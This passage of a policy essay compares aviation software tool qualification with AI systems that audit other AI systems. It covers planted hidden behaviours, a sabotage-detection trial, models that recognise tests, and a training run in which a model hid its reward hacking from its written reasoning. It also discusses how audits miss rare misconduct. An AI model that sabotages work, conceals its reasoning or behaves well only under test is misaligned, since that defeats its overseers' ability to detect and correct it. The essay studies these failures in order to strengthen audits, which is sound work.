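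A company can still use an unqualified tool as an extra check, as long as it doesn't drop any required work in return. This answers most of the objection that the rule keeps out useful tools. Suppose a language model finds 15 real faults that the engineers and their qualified analyser missed, but nobody can write a testable requirement for the model. The company can still run the model and fix all 15 faults. However, it would have to pay for the scans and investigate the alarms without saving any work elsewhere, so some companies won't bother.

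A financial supervisor could combine this approach with an AI scanning requirement. Banks could use any AI scanner as an extra check, but a bank that wanted to cut manual testing would have to show that the scanner found at least as many flaws as the testers it replaced. DO-330 is not specific to aviation. AdaCore, a software tools company, explains that other industries can adopt it by setting their own criteria and levels.

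### Evidence and custom

It is hard to tell how much tool qualification contributes to aviation's safety. The FAA attributes the industry's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and managing risks in service. Tool qualification is a small part of this, and airliner manufacturers largely follow the same guidance, so there is no obvious comparison group.

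Even without such data, there is a strong case for demanding more evidence when people rely more on a tool, because a tool that replaces people has to find the faults they would have found. The exact levels are more a matter of convention. Expert committees agreed on them, and DO-330 sets no minimum recall for a TQL-5 tool. The table doesn't show that TQL-4 is strict enough for a tool that justifies dropping tests of Level A software, or that TQL-5 would be too lax.

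Manufacturers could test this with their own records. A company whose software has been in service for ten years will know of some faults that escaped its original checks. It could run the qualified analyser and an unqualified language model on the original code and count how many of those faults each finds. If the analyser missed faults of a type that its requirements covered, the qualification tests were too easy. If the language model found many more faults than the analyser, the company would have some evidence for giving it credit, provided that the model's training data did not include the faults or their repairs.

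## AI systems that test and audit other AI systems

Before an analyser can replace a check on flight software, someone must specify what it has to find. Developers of language models cannot do that for the faults that worry them most, such as a tendency to deceive users or an unintended goal. They look for these faults in alignment audits, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intended. Other language models now do much of this auditing. Anthropic published its first detailed assessment of this kind in May 2025, in the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

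The main reason to use AI systems to audit other AI systems is the volume of work. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, audits take researchers a lot of time, and people working unaided may fall behind as companies release more models with more behaviours to check. Some work is also too long or too specialised for a person to judge alone. If a model writes 20,000 lines of code overnight, nobody can read them closely by morning, but a second model can flag the passages that most need a person's attention.

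### What an auditor model does

A tester who wants to find out whether a new model lies to cover up its mistakes could invent an accounting firm, write its emails and ledgers, give the model a task that is bound to go wrong, reply as a client would, and read the transcript. Each scenario might take a day. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool released in October 2025, automates most of this work. The tester writes a short description of the situation as an instruction. An auditor model then plays the client, makes up the emails and ledgers, and adapts when the model under test does something unexpected. A judge model scores the transcript for signs of misbehaviour.

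In the first published run of Petri, Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 instructions. The tests drew out deception, cooperation with harmful requests and attempts to undermine oversight, so the method does find faults in real models. The run could not measure what share of the models' faults Petri found, because nobody knew the total.

AI can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. That reasoning may show a problem that the answer does not. AI can investigate a model without starting from a particular suspicion, too. Anthropic's investigator agent can chat with a model, search its training data and examine its internal calculations. In one demonstration, the agent guessed from those calculations that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked and found that it did.

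Automated audits are now a regular part of system cards. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also reports an automated alignment audit, in its section on the risk of losing control of a model.

### Finding faults that researchers planted

Researchers can measure what an audit misses by planting the fault themselves. In an early exercise at Anthropic, one group trained a model with a secret defect, and four teams of people tried to find it. The model had learned to exploit errors in the programs that score answers during training, and this caused 52 odd habits. Three of the four teams found the cause.

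Anthropic later gave the same challenge to its investigator agent, which succeeded in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time. This suggests that the many copies failed in similar ways or that correct answers were sometimes lost when the findings were combined. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this challenge, so its success rate on an unfamiliar one might be lower.

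Anthropic's other two agents had easier tasks and did better. One builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The failures were mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. Because the sample was so small, its true detection rate could be from about 35% to 93%. It has also found behaviours that nobody planted, including a "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in the Claude 4 system card.

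Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, arguing against AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the versions to deny the behaviour when asked. An investigator agent then audited each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

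| Auditor | Test | Faults found | Left for people to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator agent | One model with a hidden goal | 13% of attempts | – |
| Many investigator agents, combined | The same model | 42% of attempts | – |
| Agent holding many conversations | 10 planted behaviours | 7 | Many suspicious transcripts |
| AuditBench agent, chat only | 56 models | About 37% of audits | Up to 10 guesses per audit |
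| AuditBench agent, best tools | The same 56 models | Over 50% of audits | Up to 10 guesses per audit |

The AuditBench agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, so up to nine could be wrong even in a successful audit. A developer who didn't know the answer would have to investigate all ten, and in about half of the audits all ten would be wrong.

Averages of 37% or 50% also hide large differences between behaviours. The agent nearly always found flattery, because the flattering models did it in almost every reply. But it missed a model that gave gushing feedback only to Anthropic's researchers, until the agent had a tool that made the model write sample messages from its users. For some of the models that argued against AI regulation, the agent's success rate was 0% with chat alone, so repeating the chat-only audit would probably have added nothing. With a tool that reads a model's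 internal state, its success rate on those models was 88%.

The agent also found planted behaviours more easily when the researchers had trained the model on written descriptions of them than when they had used examples. No single figure can therefore describe the share of faults an auditor finds. Similarly, AI scanners did far better on freshly planted flaws than on old code like curl's.

When Sheshadri and colleagues checked each tool's output separately, they found that it often contained the evidence needed to identify a fault, but the agent using the tool didn't benefit. The agent might use the tool five or ten times and then go back to ordinary chat, follow a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour and treat it as unimportant. Radiologists make a similar mistake when they dismiss a cancer that the software has correctly marked. A regulator that approved auditing tools one at a time,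 without testing the agent that uses them, could easily approve a combination that doesn't work.

### A person, an AI auditor and three saboteurs

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help build and assess new ones, so a model that sabotaged this work could make its successor less safe. The company has cited its audits as evidence that current models are unlikely to do this. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the audits are reliable enough to support that claim.

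Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage, and prepared two harmless versions. An internal version of Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

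The AI auditor's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteur models. The judge had nearly always flagged the other two models' incriminating transcripts, but the final report left those transcripts out. The two models' average scores were also no worse than the harmless models' scores. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

An average hides rare misconduct. Suppose a judge scores 2,100 transcripts from 1 to 10 and gives ordinary ones a 2. If ten transcripts contain sabotage and score 9, the average rises from 2 to only 2.03. All five models also behaved badly in other, less systematic ways, which made the averages even less informative. Treutlein and colleagues think the AI would have caught the sabotaging models on its own if the harmless models had behaved as well as the Claude models on sale. That may be right, but a developer can't assume a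 new model behaves that well before auditing it.

The AI's report caught a third of the saboteurs and the person caught the rest. In the break-even test, this makes *k*, the share of remaining faults that people still catch, equal to 1. This evidence is encouraging but weak. Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly about 3% of the time, and catching three saboteurs out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Bowman also knew that the task was to find saboteurs. A reviewer who has audited ten sound models in a row, with a release date approaching, may read the eleventh set of transcripts less suspiciously.

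The trial had no group of people working without the AI, so it didn't measure *h*, the share that people find alone. But *h* would probably have been low in the time available, because writing and running 2,100 test conversations by hand would take 350 hours at ten minutes each.

### How much an audit score means

Treutlein and colleagues warn that their absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately provocative mix of test situations. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models under the same conditions. If a developer reports a misbehaviour score of 1.8 this year, down from 2.1 last year, the improvement may be real, or the developer may have changed the situations or the judge. If regulators set a maximum score, developers would have an incentive to choose easy situations.

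The score also depends on whether the judge model agrees with people. Overall agreement is a poor measure of this when misconduct is rare, just as accuracy is when vulnerable code is rare. Developers should instead report how often the judge flags transcripts that people consider serious. In the saboteur trial, that rate was apparently high for the transcripts people read. But Bowman mostly read transcripts that the judge had scored highly, so his reading was not a good test of whether the judge had missed other serious ones.

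Reading a random sample of low-scoring transcripts would help. If people read 300 of them and find nothing serious, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-scoring transcripts are serious. In an audit of 2,100 transcripts, nearly 20 could still be serious, more than the ten in the example above. A model with a rare fault can therefore pass both the judge and a fairly laborious human check.

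### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, has published excerpts of models' reasoning about whether hidden tests exist or whether somebody is monitoring them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of its tests on biological, chemical and similar weapons.

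An audit can become much weaker if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 200. An audit of 2,100 conversations should contain about ten cases. If the model recognises 90% of the conversations as tests and behaves well in those, the expected number falls to about one. There is then a 35% chance that the audit contains no cases, and even a perfect judge would have nothing to report.

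Running more tests helps only if the model mistakes some of them for real use. If a model recognises every test that a particular auditor writes, 20,000 conversations will reveal no more than 2,000. None of the models in the saboteur trial had been trained to recognise tests, and Treutlein and colleagues list this as a gap for future trials to fill. Their result is therefore evidence about models that don't react to an audit.

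Developers value a model's written reasoning partly because reading it can reveal that the model has recognised a test. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Google's training accident

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only as long as training doesn't reward the model for making it look good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly.

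*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% drop, although the number it didn't mention had roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A monitor that searched for hacking-related words would have shown an even larger drop.

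This was one small run and not part of any product, so the percentages may not apply to other models. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A regulator could cause the same problem without any accident by requiring a model's reasoning to be free of suspicious passages before release. Developers would then be under pressure to train the model until such passages disappeared. A safer rule would require developers to keep and report these passages without making their absence a condition of release.

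Developers can also get a clean audit without training a model to pass it, by choosing a version that passes, much as a company can rescan its code until a report comes back clean. Developers often run the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training. If 20 snapshots all have the same fault, and an audit has an independent 80% chance of catching it each time, there is about a 99% chance that at least one snapshot passes. The developer can then release that snapshot and truthfully report a clean audit in its system card.

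### What the rules ask for

Neither the EU's rules nor the main American bills appear to require AI-run tests. But the state-of-the-art standard in the EU's code of practice may start to effectively require them, now that several leading developers publish automated audits. The EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for evaluating its own model, so the provider would normally choose the auditor model, the judge and the test situations.

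In the United States, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and mentions no requirement that AI run the tests. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who would do the testing, which would largely determine who chose any AI model used as an auditor.

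| Rule or proposal | Who tests | Who would probably choose the auditor model |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The provider | The provider |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The verifier |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The verifier |

The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

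Any of these testers will probably use AI because they will have too few people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement for government assessment before release is effective only if the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. A law that sets a deadline for each assessment but funds only a small staff would in effect require automated audits.

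The SAFE AI Act might limit them, because one clause would let CAISI make developers "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues interpret this as including the power to ban fully automated AI research. If auditing counts as part of that research, CAISI could stop a developer from relying on an audit that no person had reviewed. But "oversight" could mean reading the incriminating transcripts or only signing the summary. The saboteur trial suggests that people who relied on the summary would have missed two out of three saboteurs.

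Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer private verifiers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. The payment card industry already has such a market for scans, and its customers have an incentive to choose a lenient vendor. AI verifiers could face even more pressure to be lenient, because the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers, and losing one as a customer would mean losing about a fifth of the market. The Institute suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent with so few developers.

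In September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent. For automated audits, independence has to cover the auditor model as well as the company that runs it. An outside firm that audits a Claude model with another Claude model has no financial stake in the result, but the auditor model may share the blind spots of the model it is testing. A rule could require at least one auditor model from a different developer, but even that may not be enough, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

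### What carries over from software and medicine

The base-rate effect also applies to AI audits. If ten of 2,100 transcripts contain serious misconduct, and a judge has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, only about 7% of the transcripts it flags will contain serious misconduct. People will therefore read only the highest-scoring transcripts or ask another model to summarise them, and *r* will depend on how well these methods work.

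Automation bias probably affects human auditors too, because they read a tool's output under time pressure. Nobody has measured how large the effect is in this setting. If mammography is a guide, a report that misses a problem will mislead auditors more than a false alarm will.

Shared errors are likely to be a greater problem when AI audits AI than in software scanning, because an auditor model and its target may share a developer, training data and methods. A scanner and a bank's payroll program have different makers and work in different ways. In preparing the saboteur trial, Treutlein and colleagues trained the saboteurs from the same model they used as a judge to measure how often the saboteurs misbehaved. The judge worked well enough because the misconduct was blatant. If the two models had shared a mistaken standard of acceptable behaviour, the judge might have approved the misconduct.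 An auditor model could even have the same unintended goal as its target, which is not a risk with a conventional scanner.

The faults are also harder to list. Language models have no equivalent of a cancer registry. People may not agree on whether a behaviour is a fault, and a test for it may not exist yet. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contained, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for it came later.

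AI auditing has a clear advantage because researchers can test it on planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their tools in more than 11,000 audits of models whose faults they already knew, whereas researchers studying CAD needed years to collect enough cancers. Researchers can also repeat a test as often as they like with an AI auditor that starts afresh each time, but people can play an auditing game only once before they know the answer. AI auditing could therefore become the best-measured practice among these cases if developers and regulators make the effort.

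The measurements will still depend on how realistic the planted faults are. Researchers usually add them in a short extra round of training, while a fault that developed over months of ordinary training might leave different traces. AuditBench found large differences even between two ways of planting the same behaviour, so natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

### The case for requiring AI audits

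Without AI audits, most of a model's behaviour would go unchecked. People can write and read a few hundred test conversations before a release, but a widely used model may have millions of conversations a day. People probably find almost none of the faults that only appear in unusual situations. An AI auditor that found even a third of these faults would therefore improve safety, however little attention people paid to the rest.

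A requirement would also help with developers who would otherwise test little. Anthropic and xAI published automated audits voluntarily, and a developer in a hurry could decide not to. These audits cost little compared with training a frontier model, and free tools such as Petri already exist.

This is a good reason to run the audits, but a much weaker one for treating a clean result as proof that a model is safe or letting a developer cut other tests. Aviation separates extra checks from credited ones for this reason. A regulator could require every frontier developer to run an AI audit as an extra check now, and give credit for it only after the developer shows what the audit catches.

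An outside body could plant several faults in copies of a model about to be released, mix these with untouched copies and give them all to the developer's auditors. It would record which faults the AI's report caught by itself and which ones people caught after reading the transcripts. A few reviewers should also work without the AI's scores and summaries, to estimate *h*. The copies would need careful security, since some would be deliberately harmful, and the faults would have to change each year so that developers could not prepare for them.

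Regulators could also require developers to keep the transcripts of every audit. When a released model misbehaves in a way the audit didn't report, investigators could search the transcripts for that behaviour. If it appears there, the judge or the reviewers overlooked it. Otherwise, either the auditor never created a situation that would trigger it, or the model recognised the test and behaved differently.
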